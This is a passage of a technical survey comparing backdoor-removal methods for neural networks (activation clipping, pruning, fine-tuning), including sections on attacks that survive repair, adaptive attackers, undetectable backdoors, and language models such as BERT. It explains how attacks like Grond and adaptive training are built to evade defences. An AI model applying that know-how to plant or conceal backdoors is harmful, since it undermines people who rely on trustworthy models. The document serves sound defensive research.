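A large set of clean images is the best reason to fine-tune. Extra images help clipping little once its bounds are stable, as UNIT's results with 2,500 and 5,000 images showed. During fine-tuning, the network can use extra images to relearn ordinary features, which is probably why Fine-Pruning lost much less accuracy in *TARE*'s tests when it had more clean data. With a few hundred images, the defender should normally try clipping first.

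Fine-tuning can also help if clipping stops the attack but leaves many triggered images in the wrong class. Training on imitation triggers with correct labels directly teaches the network to recover the source class. The defender can estimate recovered accuracy by planting a backdoor in a copy of the network, which Wu and Wang suggest doing to choose settings. The results above cover only clean accuracy and ASR, so they don't show how much fine-tuning would improve recovered accuracy.

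Fine-tuning suits software and chips that can't run clipped layers, because it leaves the network's structure unchanged. An adapter needs extra operations only if the defender stores it separately. The defender can instead add the adapter's product $BA$ to the weight matrix $W$ once, which produces an ordinary matrix of the same size, and subtract it later to undo the repair. With the other methods, the defender should keep a copy of the original file in case the repair damages the network.

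## Clipping, pruning and fine-tuning compared on the same models

Most of the results so far come from separate studies that used different attacks, networks and amounts of clean data, so an attack success rate (ASR) of 5% in one study can be a better result than 2% in another. Two teams that developed clipping methods compared them with older repairs on the same backdoored networks. These comparisons are fairer, but they are not neutral because each team was testing its own method.

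### UNIT and seven other methods

Cheng and colleagues used 14 backdoor attacks on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with a poisoning rate of 10%. They repaired each network separately with UNIT and seven other methods, and gave every method 2,500 clean images.

| Method | What it does | Average clean accuracy (%) | Average ASR (%) | Median ASR (%) | Highest ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
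| No repair | – | 94.26 | 98.39 | 99.8 | 100.00 |
| UNIT | Clips | 91.77 | 3.20 | 1.7 | 15.03 (Adap-Blend) |
| SEAM | Fine-tunes | 91.48 | 8.08 | 3.1 | 24.19 (Adap-Blend) |
| NAD (distillation) | Fine-tunes | 90.85 | 12.92 | 4.6 | 52.97 (reflection) |
| Neural Cleanse | Fine-tunes | 91.36 | 18.80 | 1.8 | 97.88 (SIG) |
| Fine-Pruning | Prunes, then fine-tunes | 89.67 | 20.22 | 5.9 | 84.51 (reflection) |
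| I-BAU | Fine-tunes | 90.02 | 24.36 | 11.8 | 87.85 (reflection) |
| ANP | Prunes | 91.01 | 27.31 | 17.5 | 93.28 (reflection) |
| Plain fine-tuning | Fine-tunes | 90.57 | 28.37 | 22.2 | 74.77 (reflection) |

The paper gives only averages; the medians are calculated from its 14 individual results. SEAM's individual results average 8.25%, although the paper gives 8.08%.

UNIT had the best average on both measures. The general type of repair doesn't explain the ranking, because SEAM and plain fine-tuning both change the weights, yet SEAM came second and fine-tuning came last. Clean accuracy differed by only about 2 points between the best and worst methods.

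A few difficult attacks account for most of the differences in average ASR. Neural Cleanse has almost the same median ASR as UNIT, but it failed against reflection triggers and SIG, a clean-label attack that adds faint stripes. Without those two attacks, its average would fall from 18.80% to 6.01%. Fine-Pruning failed against reflection triggers and an input-specific trigger, which together make up nearly 60% of its total ASR across all attacks. I-BAU failed against reflection triggers and two input-specific triggers.

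The average weights all 14 attacks equally, but an attacker can choose the one that works best. The highest ASR may therefore matter more to a defender, and UNIT's advantage is clearer on that measure. No attack succeeded more than 15.03% of the time against UNIT or 24.19% against SEAM, while each of the other six methods left at least one attack working more than half the time.

Another defense had a lower ASR than UNIT against four attacks. Neural Cleanse did better against the BadNets patch (0.34%, compared with 0.78% for UNIT) and against ISSBA, which uses input-specific triggers (0.46%, compared with 1.57%). SEAM reduced SIG's ASR to 0.68%, compared with 1.74% for UNIT. Against WaNet, UNIT's 2.44% was the sixth-lowest of the eight, and ANP's 0.61% was the lowest. ANP, SEAM, Fine-Pruning and NAD all had lower ASR and higher clean accuracy than UNIT against this attack. Cheng and colleagues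 suggest that WaNet's warping resembles natural features, so its activations are harder to tell apart from clean ones.

All four of those gaps are smaller than 2 points, and the table gives a single result for each attack. UNIT left an ASR of 4.91% on the other network with a blended trigger mentioned earlier, which would have ranked it sixth against that trigger here instead of first. Differences of a few points are therefore weak evidence of which method is better. There is stronger evidence for UNIT's advantage against reflections, where it left an ASR of 6.63% and the next-best method, SEAM, left 21.37%.

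Cheng and colleagues also compared UNIT with five newer methods, but on fewer attacks. Against the Instagram filter, UNIT's ASR was 4.98%, compared with 8.55% for FST, 9.91% for FT-SAM, 14.50% for RNP and 48.08% for CLP. FST kept slightly more clean accuracy than UNIT (91.93% compared with 91.43%). UNIT was less effective against two newer clean-label attacks, NARCISSUS and COMBAT.

### Fewer poisoned images

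Cheng and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with poisoning rates of 1% and 0.1%. At 0.1%, the attacker alters only 50 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, but every attack still succeeded more than 93% of the time without repair. The table shows the ASR (%) after repair, alongside the results from the main comparison, which used a 10% poisoning rate.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Fine-Pruning | NAD | ANP | UNIT |
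|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 10% | 3.52 | 4.79 | 3.26 | 0.78 |
| BadNets patch | 1% | 52.32 | 38.62 | 7.56 | 0.85 |
| BadNets patch | 0.1% | 99.84 | 49.05 | 37.27 | 1.44 |
| Blend | 10% | 2.01 | 3.32 | 16.79 | 1.18 |
| Blend | 1% | 29.69 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Blend | 0.1% | 41.56 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| WaNet | 10% | 1.48 | 1.91 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| WaNet | 1% | 5.77 | 10.43 | 1.48 | 2.19 |
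| WaNet | 0.1% | 9.89 | 21.39 | 1.44 | 4.07 |

The UNIT paper concludes that Fine-Pruning, NAD and ANP get worse at low poisoning rates while UNIT remains robust. All three did get worse against the BadNets patch, and Fine-Pruning did against every trigger. But NAD and ANP worked better against the blended trigger at the low rates than at 10%, and ANP beat UNIT against WaNet at all three rates.

UNIT's stability makes sense, because even a network trained on only 50 examples with the trigger must learn to weight the trigger more heavily than the evidence for the correct class. UNIT lost more accuracy than usual on the BadNets network with 0.1% poisoning. Its clean accuracy fell by 3.83 points, nearly twice the permitted loss, although ANP lost 7.60 points on the same network.

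The test left out SEAM, which had the second-lowest average in the main comparison, and Neural Cleanse, which had the second-lowest median. It therefore doesn't show whether the strongest fine-tuning methods also work when so few images are poisoned.

### Pruning and fine-tuning in Wang and colleagues' tests

Wang and colleagues compared MM-BM, MMAC and MMDF with four of the same methods on the six CIFAR-10 attacks described earlier. Their table lists 500 clean images for Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning, 200 for NAD, 100 for I-BAU and 50 for the clipping methods, but doesn't show whether these are totals. They must be numbers per class, because the corresponding CIFAR-100 table lists 5, which couldn't cover 100 classes. The clipping methods therefore had 500 images in total, and the four older methods had two to ten times as many.

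The table gives ASR followed by recovered accuracy, in per cent.

| Trigger or attack | Neural Cleanse | NAD | Fine-Pruning | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images in total | 5,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Chessboard | 63.72 / 31.98 | 2.92 / 79.88 | 55.53 / 19.25 | 3.16 / 84.59 |
| BadNets patch | 28.13 / 62.03 | 5.52 / 81.31 | 86.49 / 10.91 | 2.45 / 85.49 |
| Blended patch | 71.01 / 25.84 | 1.92 / 86.43 | 84.44 / 14.47 | 6.61 / 82.45 |
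| WaNet | 99.64 / 0.30 | 18.03 / 65.33 | 0.37 / 83.03 | 4.62 / 81.95 |
| Input-specific | 86.10 / 11.24 | 5.96 / 72.07 | 4.09 / 86.04 | 1.62 / 80.59 |
| Clean-label | 20.72 / 83.85 | 10.54 / 76.11 | 13.81 / 74.60 | 35.59 / 56.95 |
| Average | 61.55 / 35.87 | 7.48 / 76.86 | 40.79 / 48.05 | 9.01 / 78.67 |
| Average clean accuracy | 80.98 | 83.32 | 90.22 | 88.54 |

Neural Cleanse's two figures for the clean-label attack add up to more than 100%. An image can't be in both the target class and its source class, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

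I-BAU and MMAC performed about equally well. MMAC was slightly better at stopping attacks, with an average ASR of 6.68%, but slightly worse on clean images, with 87.96% accuracy. Its recovered accuracy was 78.78%, and it needed half as many images as I-BAU. MMDF was better than both, with an average ASR of 1.30% and 82.15% recovered accuracy, but it has to run two networks. MM-BM's average ASR was 16.65%, almost entirely because of the chessboard pattern.

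Fine-tuning recovered the source class more often than clipping did when the trigger was a chessboard pattern. I-BAU assigned 84.59% of triggered images to their source class and NAD 79.88%, compared with 67.35% for MMDF and 52.12% for MMAC. The chessboard is a small additive change, the kind that I-BAU trains against. However, NAD reduced accuracy on the chessboard networks from 91.26% to 81.28%.

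### The same method, very different results

Both teams used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, so an older method should perform similarly in both comparisons. Often it didn't, as these ASRs show.

| Method and attack | Wang and colleagues (%) | Cheng and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning, BadNets patch | 86.49 | 3.52 |
| Fine-Pruning, input-specific | 4.09 | 82.20 |
| Neural Cleanse, WaNet | 99.64 | 0.97 |
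| I-BAU, input-specific | 1.62 | 62.45 |

Wang and colleagues say Fine-Pruning doesn't change the weights, so they presumably left out its final fine-tuning step. This omission might explain their poor result against the BadNets patch, but not why their version did so much better against the input-specific trigger. The number of clean images doesn't explain the I-BAU results either, since I-BAU did worse with the larger set.

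Results also differ between other studies. I-BAU left a much lower average ASR than NAD in Zhu and colleagues' tests but a higher one in Cheng and colleagues' comparison, although both teams used 2,500 clean images. ANP left an average ASR of 1.2% in its developers' tests with 500 images, compared with 27.31% here with 2,500. The studies used different sets of attacks, which explains some of these differences.

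Settings probably account for some of it as well. Cheng and colleagues say they tuned the other methods for the best performance, but not how they measured it. Tuning by ASR would have used information that a real defender wouldn't have, while tuning mainly by clean accuracy may have led them to choose settings that left backdoors intact. Their plain fine-tuning made 20 passes through the clean images, starting at a learning rate of 0.01 and cutting it tenfold every four passes. The last 12 passes therefore used a rate of 0.0001 or less and can't have changed the weights much.

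UNIT used the same 2-point limit on accuracy loss for every attack, but its developers could refine the method and its default settings on the same kind of network they later used to compare it with others. Researchers also have a stronger reason to investigate when their own method fails than when a competing method does.

### How researchers test defences

In the survey *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) examined the tests in 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. The typical paper used three datasets, one to five attacks, and five or six other defences for comparison.

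More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The introduction and conclusion are inconsistent about whether those papers also used other datasets. Only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. About 58% considered an attacker who knows the defence, although according to the introduction, researchers almost never test this. Around 5% reported running times.

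UNIT's evaluation is broader than most by these standards, with 14 attacks, running times and results for clean networks. But its main comparison uses CIFAR-10 and a ResNet, the dataset and network family that Abad and colleagues found most often. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), another survey, adds that papers on repair often make inconsistent assumptions about what the attacker and defender can do.

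Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments, with 16 defences, five attacks, four network architectures and three datasets. The defences included NAD and I-BAU but none of the three clipping methods. On CIFAR-100 with 5% poisoning, NAD left an average ASR of 20.5% and clean accuracy of 61.8%, while I-BAU left an ASR of 25.9% and clean accuracy of 38.6%. I-BAU reduced clean accuracy about as much when there was no backdoor, to 39.6%. On ImageNet-1K, both methods severely reduced accuracy. Only Metasift worked well there, but it acts before training begins, so it can't help someone who has only a finished network.

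The paper used the default settings from each method's published code and acknowledges that this probably made several defences look worse than they are. Using the defaults may still be realistic, because a defender who doesn't have the trigger has little basis for choosing better settings.

Abad and colleagues also repeated one experiment ten times, using a BadNets attack on CIFAR-100 with 0.5% poisoning. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences. This is another reason to be cautious about tables with one result per attack.

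### Independent tests of clipping

At least one team besides its developers has tested MM-BM. Xu and colleagues measured an ASR of 28.07% after using it against a BadNets attack, far above the 1.49% that Wang and colleagues reported. The networks and training differed, so both results could be correct, but a defender can't count on the lower one. MM-BM's second place in the IEEE Trojan Removal Competition is better evidence that it can work outside its developers' own experiments.

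None of the studies discussed so far independently tests UNIT or MMAC, so the evidence that these methods outperform pruning and fine-tuning comes only from their developers' comparisons. A more convincing test would have another team repair several networks per attack, using the same clean images for every method and choosing settings without access to the trigger.

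## Attacks that survive removal

In its main comparison, UNIT reduced 13 of 14 attacks to an attack success rate (ASR) below 7%. Other attacks remain much more effective after the repair because they violate one of its assumptions. Clipping works if the trigger pushes some activations above the level needed to classify clean images, and pruning works if the backdoor sits in neurons that stand out. An attacker who knows this can choose a trigger, or train the network, so that neither condition holds.

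### Triggers that resemble ordinary features

Adap-Blend, the only one of the 14 attacks that stayed above 7%, uses a picture blended into the image as its trigger. Some training images with the trigger keep their correct labels, so the trigger doesn't fully reliably predict the target class, and the network learns a weaker link between the two. The attacker compensates by using a stronger version of the trigger on the finished network.

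This makes clean and triggered images look alike when a defender compares the activations of a whole layer. Cheng and colleagues argue that the images still differ in individual neurons, where UNIT acts. Their results fit that argument. With plenty of clean images, UNIT left an ASR of 15.03%, compared with 18.25% for Neural Cleanse, 19.97% for I-BAU and 69.51% for ANP.

The fine-tuning method FST can largely remove the Adap-Blend backdoor. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Koffas and colleagues, 2025), the attack succeeded 99.67% of the time on a ResNet-18. FST reduced that to 1.19% and left clean accuracy at 90.91%, while plain fine-tuning reduced the attack's success rate only to 98.73%.

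The clean-label attacks NARCISSUS and COMBAT are harder for UNIT. NARCISSUS uses a faint pattern that exploits features of the target class, so the trigger acts as strong evidence for that class. If the target class is "bird", a trigger on a picture of a ship could raise a bird-recognising neuron to a level that real birds often produce, which is within the neuron's normal range. A clipping bound low enough to prevent this would also make real birds harder to recognise.

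The $2\tau$ inequality also gives less reason to expect high activations in this case, because it assumes that the training set includes source-class images with the target label. A clean-label attacker adds no such images. During training, the trigger appears only on real members of the target class, so it doesn't have to outweigh evidence for another class.

NARCISSUS probably survives because its trigger resembles the target class. Correct labels alone can't explain its survival, because UNIT reduced the success rates of two older clean-label attacks to below 2%, and neither of their triggers resembles the target class.

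Cheng and colleagues compared UNIT with five other repairs on both attacks, using 2,500 clean images and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives clean accuracy, then ASR, in per cent. Super-FT is fine-tuning with a special learning-rate schedule.

| Repair | NARCISSUS | COMBAT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.67 / 95.48 | 94.00 / 88.74 |
| CLP (pruning) | 87.98 / 84.64 | 90.07 / 50.93 |
| RNP (pruning) | 89.17 / 79.96 | 90.99 / 72.57 |
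| FST (fine-tuning) | 86.86 / 41.49 | 91.66 / 73.79 |
| FT-SAM (fine-tuning) | 89.12 / 43.61 | 89.22 / 62.42 |
| Super-FT (fine-tuning) | 89.31 / 59.48 | 90.61 / 59.31 |
| UNIT (clipping) | 88.74 / 37.97 | 90.13 / 48.58 |

UNIT has the lowest ASR in both columns, but more than a third of the NARCISSUS attacks and nearly half of the COMBAT attacks still worked. It also lost almost 4 points of clean accuracy on each network, about twice its intended limit, so the test had in effect already tried a looser one. Its lead over the second-best method, 3.5 points for NARCISSUS and 2.4 for COMBAT, is too small to mean much with one network per attack.

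Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that UNIT falls short against these attacks. They suggest that the attacks may change the distribution of activations too subtly for UNIT to find a useful boundary. That is plausible, but they haven't tested it, since their plots of clean and triggered activations include neither attack.

A trigger that shows an ordinary object is easier to remove than an optimised pattern. Xu, Koffas and colleagues shrank a picture of a car to 8 by 8 pixels and used it as the trigger for the target class "automobile", keeping the training labels correct. The attack succeeded 74.64% of the time before repair. The trigger's resemblance to its target class protected it from pruning with CLP, which left the success rate at 70.66%. FT-SAM, the better kind of fine-tuning, cut the rate to 9.38%. The researchers suggest that one picture of a car can't represent the features of its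 class as well as a pattern optimised to do so.

### Attackers who train against the repair

All of these attacks could have been designed without considering clipping. An adaptive attack is a harder test because the attacker knows the defence and trains the network to evade it.

Cheng and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on UNIT, all with a BadNets patch on a ResNet-18. In the first, the attacker added a training penalty for any difference between a clean image's activations and those of the same image with the trigger. At its highest weight, the penalty cut the average squared difference from 0.1108 to 0.0015 and lowered accuracy before repair by only 1.4 points. But UNIT still reduced the attack success rate from 100% to between 0.73% and 1.07% at every weight. They conclude that UNIT can clip activations even when they are only slightly too high.

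The test may have been an easy one for UNIT. The penalty treats every difference in activations alike, but an attacker only needs to keep activations within UNIT's bounds, so much of the penalty's effect may have gone into removing differences that UNIT would never have clipped. UNIT was also not used during training, so nothing rewarded the network for assigning triggered images to the target class after clipping.

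The penalty can also fall without hiding the trigger. If training halves every activation in a layer and doubles the next layer's weights, the output stays the same, but the squared difference falls to a quarter. UNIT's starting bounds, which are based on means and standard deviations, would halve as well, so the trigger's activations would exceed them by the same proportion as before. Activations about 8.6 times smaller would account for the whole drop from 0.1108 to 0.0015. The published figures aren't scaled by the size of the clean activations, so they don't rule this out.

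In the second test, the trigger worked on images from only one class. The attacker also trained the network on triggered images from the other classes with their correct labels, so the backdoor had to depend partly on ordinary features of the source class. Across five pairs of source and target class, UNIT reduced the ASR for the source class from about 98% to between 0% and 4.40%. In the third test, the trigger was a yellow flower, and the attacker trained the network to ignore noisy copies of it. UNIT reduced the ASR to about 1%. These two attacks make the backdoor more selective, but the trigger is still a patch that the network can respond to very strongly.

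Wang and colleagues also tested MMAC, the clipping method that limits the margin, against a stronger attacker who controls the training, knows exactly how MMAC and MMDF work, and has the defender's clean images. The attacker can therefore calculate the bounds that the defender would choose, train the network to respond to the trigger with those bounds in place, and penalise only the activations that exceed them. The attacker updates the bounds as the network changes.

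The trigger was again a BadNets patch on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows the results as the penalty increased. The ASR without a repair was 100% in every row.

| Penalty weight | Clean accuracy without repair (%) | ASR after MMAC (%) | ASR after MMDF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90.03 | 2.48 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 88.68 | 15.76 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 82.33 | 39.40 | 5.57 |
| 10 | 77.77 | 53.08 | 2.28 |

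With the heaviest penalty, more than half of the attacks survived clipping, but the network was nearly 14 points less accurate than the ordinary BadNets networks in the same study, which averaged 91.63%. Wang and colleagues conclude that their methods are robust, because a user would probably reject such an inaccurate network. The second row is more worrying, because the ASR rose to nearly 16% with an accuracy loss of about 3 points, which could easily pass unnoticed if the user doesn't know how accurate the network should be.

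MMDF did much better than MMAC alone because it compares the original network with the clipped one. With the heaviest penalty, 53.08% of the attacks got past MMAC and 2.28% got past MMDF, so clipping must have reduced the target class's margin abnormally on most of the images that got past MMAC, even when it didn't change the label. The results don't include recovered accuracy, so they don't show how many of these images MMDF classified correctly.

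The near-perfect results for UNIT don't show that it resists adaptive attacks better than MMAC, because UNIT was tested against a general penalty on differences, while MMAC was tested against an attacker who used MMAC's own bounds. Neither team combined an adaptive attack with a trigger that is already hard to clip, such as the faint chessboard, so the accuracy that Wang and colleagues' attacker had to give up may be specific to the patch.

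### Backdoors that leave no neuron standing out

Xu, Koffas and colleagues asked why attacks designed to be stealthy so often fail against pruning and fine-tuning. For each of the 12 existing attacks they compared, at least one of these repairs reduced the ASR below 60%, their threshold for defeating an attack. Many of the attacks hide the trigger from people, and others make triggered and clean images look alike inside the network, but both kinds leave the backdoor visible in the weights.

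To show this, they measured the trigger-activated change (TAC) of 512 channels in a late layer of each network. In the backdoored networks, some channels had a far higher TAC than any in a clean network. They then switched off the channels with the highest TAC. For all ten attacks in that test, some TAC cut-off removed the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high. A defender can't calculate TAC without the trigger, but the result shows that the backdoor could be separated from the network's normal function.

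That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that backdoors from advanced attacks are mainly in hybrid neurons. As in the RNP tests, either the networks had few hybrid neurons or other neurons could take over their function. But the 12 attacks in this comparison didn't include the reflection attack, which gave the clearest evidence for hybrid neurons.

A less visible trigger can make the backdoor easier to remove. The four pruning methods left an average ASR of 33.90% for the BadNets patch and 2.59% for WaNet's subtle warping. Xu, Koffas and colleagues conjecture that a network needs more influential internal features to respond to a smaller change in the picture, and that these features make the backdoor easier to find.

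Their own attack, Grond, is designed to avoid this. Its trigger is a faint pattern that changes each colour value by at most 8 out of 255 and, like that of NARCISSUS, draws on features of the target class. The attacker also controls the training and keeps any channel from having unusually large weights, so the backdoor spreads across many channels. When the researchers switched off Grond's highest-TAC channels, clean accuracy fell, which had not happened with the earlier attacks.

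The next table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, for three attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training images poisoned. BTI-DBF(U) trains a generator to imitate the trigger and then fine-tunes the network on the imitations.

| Repair | BadNets | NARCISSUS | Grond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99.64 | 98.04 |
| Fine-Pruning | 71.71 | 96.54 | 99.73 |
| ANP | 1.06 | 49.18 | 94.01 |
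| CLP | 49.02 | 97.82 | 87.89 |
| RNP | 13.82 | 94.59 | 85.22 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 43.96 | 92.91 | 94.28 |
| FT-SAM | 2.84 | 23.98 | 80.07 |
| I-BAU | 76.02 | 51.74 | 93.92 |
| FST | 13.10 | 54.22 | 99.92 |
| BTI-DBF(U) | 13.12 | 98.11 | 99.00 |

No repair reduced Grond's ASR below 80%. CLP and FT-SAM both target large weights, which the attacker has trained the network not to have, so their failure is unsurprising. The failure of ANP, RNP and I-BAU is more informative because they don't rely on large weights. Lower poisoning rates hardly helped the defender. With 250 poisoned images, Grond's ASR was 92.91% before repair and at least 76.92% after every method in the table.

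The attack also worked on larger images. On 200 classes from ImageNet, Grond's ASR started at 94.11% and was still at least 87.75% after FT-SAM, I-BAU and CLP. On German traffic signs, where the attacker doubled the strength of the trigger, the ASR was 71.84% after FT-SAM.

Grond was much less reliable on some other architectures than on ResNet-18. On a DenseNet-121, FT-SAM reduced its ASR to 16.91% or 23.88%, depending on which network the attacker had used to design the trigger. That choice mattered even more on a small InceptionNeXt, where FT-SAM left an ASR of 90.14% when the attacker had designed the trigger on the same architecture, but only 2.17% when they had designed it on a ResNet-18.

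The tests cover 17 defences, including methods that only detect backdoors, but none of them clips activations, so the tests don't show whether UNIT or MMAC would stop Grond. There is reason to doubt that they would, since Grond spreads small changes over many channels and its trigger resembles that of NARCISSUS, which UNIT handled badly. But a channel with ordinary weights can still have activations outside their normal range, and many small changes could still add up to an abnormal margin that MMAC would limit. Running the existing clipping methods on Grond's networks would settle this with fairly little compute.

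### What cryptography rules out

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that a network can contain a backdoor that no test running in a reasonable time can detect. This means that no such test can tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. The proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions, such as that nobody can forge a secure digital signature. This result about detection is more general than experimental findings, which can only show that a particular repair fails against a particular attack.

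"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives two constructions, one of which works with any model and uses a digital signature scheme. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If the trigger is a valid signature hidden in the input, finding a trigger by trial and error is as hard as forging a signature. This protects the backdoor from someone who can only submit inputs and see the outputs. It may not protect the backdoor from a defender who has the weights, which clipping, pruning and fine-tuning all require.

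The other construction survives even that. The defender may see the architecture, weights and training data, and the attacker must use the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data, tampering only with the algorithm's random numbers. However, the proof covers specific algorithms that learn from random features, meaning that part of the model consists of randomly chosen calculations. It doesn't cover a ResNet-18 trained in the usual way.

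Goldwasser and colleagues say their findings show that backdoors in classifiers are impossible to detect under these assumptions. That is true of the backdoors they construct, but not of every backdoor. The title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes the same distinction, and the detector in *MM-BD* found the right target class in most networks with a chessboard backdoor.

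A clipping method such as UNIT calculates its bounds from the network and some clean images. If these bounds tended to be noticeably different for backdoored networks, a defender could use them as a detector, which the proof rules out for the backdoors it covers. So for those backdoors, the bounds must look like the ones for a network without a backdoor, and clipping would stop the trigger only if those bounds happened to be tight enough.

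Removal may still be possible, because a repair doesn't have to find the backdoor first. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues pursued this in a 2025 paper, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, whose subtitle is "Backdoor removal without detection". A long-established technique called random self-reduction shows how such a thing can work. Suppose each input $x$ is a string of bits, and the correct answer $f(x)$ is 1 if an odd number of certain bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. With $\oplus$ for adding bit by bit without carrying, this rule has the property that

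$$f(x) = f(x \oplus r) \oplus f(r)$$

for any string $r$. The defender chooses $r$ at random, runs the model on $x \oplus r$ and on $r$, and combines the two answers. Each of these inputs is completely random on its own, whatever trigger $x$ contains, so the attacker has no control over what the model receives.

If the model is wrong on 1% of all possible inputs, the combined answer is wrong at most 2% of the time. Taking the majority of five attempts with different random strings lowers that to less than 0.01%, so the defender can make a backdoor useless without finding out whether the model has one.

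The trick depends on knowing the structure of the correct answers. Nobody knows a comparable rule for photographs, where adding a random picture to a stop sign produces an image with no meaningful label. So for image classifiers, the possibility of removing a backdoor without detecting it is a reason not to treat the impossibility proof as final, but provides no way to repair them.

### What each attack costs the attacker

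Adap-Blend, NARCISSUS and COMBAT require only the ability to alter training data, so they threaten people who train their own networks on images from untrusted sources. But their triggers are less reliable. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, the three attacks succeeded 82.80%, 95.48% and 88.74% of the time before any repair, compared with 100% for a BadNets patch. NARCISSUS and COMBAT are also restricted to altering images from the target class, which limits how many the attacker can poison.

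In Wang and colleagues' adaptive test, the attacker needs full control of training and access to the defender's clean images, and the resulting network is still less accurate. A defender can make this attack harder by keeping those images private, although an attacker could probably estimate similar bounds from other images of the same kind.

Grond reduces accuracy very little. A ResNet-18 backdoored with Grond classified 93.43% of clean images correctly, slightly more than the 93.13% for the BadNets network in the same tests. The attacker needs control of training and a separate, well-trained network on which to design the trigger. Anyone who publishes a network for others to download controls its training, and training the separate network on CIFAR-10 takes little compute.

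The main practical drawback of a faint trigger is that it is hard to use on physical objects. NARCISSUS and Grond make small, precise changes across the picture, which is easy for an attacker who can edit the digital file. On a real stop sign, the camera, the light and the viewing angle would distort such a pattern, and the attack would probably fail more often. A Post-it note is much easier to use on a sign, but clipping works best against that kind of trigger.

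## Transformers and language models

Nearly all the clipping results so far come from convolutional image classifiers. Today's language models and many newer image models are transformers, which process their inputs differently.

Cheng and colleagues tried UNIT on one transformer, the image classifier ViT-base. They fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets patch as the trigger, which gave 98.44% clean accuracy and an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. Clipping each attention layer reduced the ASR to 5.78% and lowered clean accuracy by 3.23 percentage points.

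Both results are worse than for the BadNets attack on a ResNet-18, where UNIT left an ASR of 0.78% and lost 2.34 points. The transformer's error rate on clean images also tripled, from 1.56% to 4.79%. The patch is one of the easiest triggers to stop by clipping, since clipping only two layers of the ResNet-18 nearly stopped it. One success against it is therefore weak evidence of how well clipping a transformer would work against reflections, Adap-Blend or NARCISSUS. Cheng and colleagues didn't try other repairs on this network, so it's also unclear whether transformers are harder to repair in general or just harder to repair by clipping.

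### What changes inside a transformer

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are small squares of an image or words and parts of words in a text. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to that list twice. The attention part adds information from other tokens, and then a small feed-forward network processes each token separately. For token $i$ in layer $l$,

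$$h_{l,i} = h_{l-1,i} + W_l^{\text{attn}} z_{l,i}^{\text{attn}} + W_l^{\text{mlp}} z_{l,i}^{\text{mlp}},$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, each $z$ holds the activations inside one of the two parts, and each $W$ holds the weights that turn them into an addition to the stream.

Like a transformer, a standard ResNet adds each block's output to a running total, but it then applies a ReLU, so the total is never negative. A transformer's running total, called the residual stream, can contain negative values, so a transformer probably needs lower bounds on these values as well as upper ones.

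Where the defender places the bounds also matters. Suppose each of 12 layers normally adds between −0.5 and 0.5 to one number in the residual stream, and the additions mostly cancel out, so the total stays between −2 and 2. Bounds on the layers' outputs would miss a trigger that makes every layer add 0.5, because each output is still within its normal range. The total would rise to 6, however, which a bound on the stream itself would catch.

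### Large activations that the model needs

Some language models need their most extreme activations, which clipping assumes a network can do without. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a handful of activations that are far larger than the rest, and tests setting them to zero in two versions of LLaMA2. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose to about 5,000 in one version and to infinity in the other. Zeroing the same number of medium-sized activations did no harm.

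These massive activations occur at only a few tokens. According to *House of Cards* (2024), they appear at the first token or the first punctuation mark, depending on the model. This is a problem for any rule that gives a neuron the same bound at every token. Suppose a neuron outputs 1,000 at the first token of a text and 1 at the other 999. Its mean is about 2 and its standard deviation about 32, so UNIT's starting bound of four standard deviations above the mean would be about 128. This bound would remove most of the activation the model needs at the first token, yet still allow a trigger to raise the neuron's output at the other tokens to about 128 times its normal value.

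The defender could set separate bounds for the tokens with massive activations, but the location of these activations can change. In Mistral-7B, they occur at the first full stop, or at the start-of-text token if the text begins with one. Bounds learned with one prompt format might therefore damage the model when someone uses another.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that zeroing massive activations badly damaged LLaMA-2-7B but not Falcon-2-11B, and found no clear way to predict which models would be damaged. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces these activations to a single layer, after which they change little across later layers or between very different inputs. Making them less uniform improved the model's performance on several tasks, so a mild intervention isn't necessarily harmful.

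Zeroing these activations changes them more than clipping would, and there seems to be no published test of clipping them. If they are that stable, a defender could measure their normal range from a few texts and clip only the values that exceed it.

### Clipping a text classifier

*BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies per-neuron clipping to a backdoored language model after training. The model is BERT, a transformer with 110 million parameters, trained to sort texts into two or four classes. No published test appears to apply per-neuron clipping to a backdoored model that generates text.

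BadActs learns an upper and a lower bound for each output of each transformer block. Its loss is the same as MM-BM's, except that it penalises the distance between the two bounds instead of the height of a single bound. The clean sets contained between 1,000 and 12,000 texts.

The attackers inserted rare words such as "cf", inserted a fixed sentence about watching a 3D movie, rewrote the text in the style of the Bible, or rewrote it with a particular sentence structure. The table gives percentages averaged over four datasets, with clipping applied to every input. The last column shows how well a model without a backdoor classified the same altered texts.

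| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Recovered accuracy | Accuracy without a backdoor |
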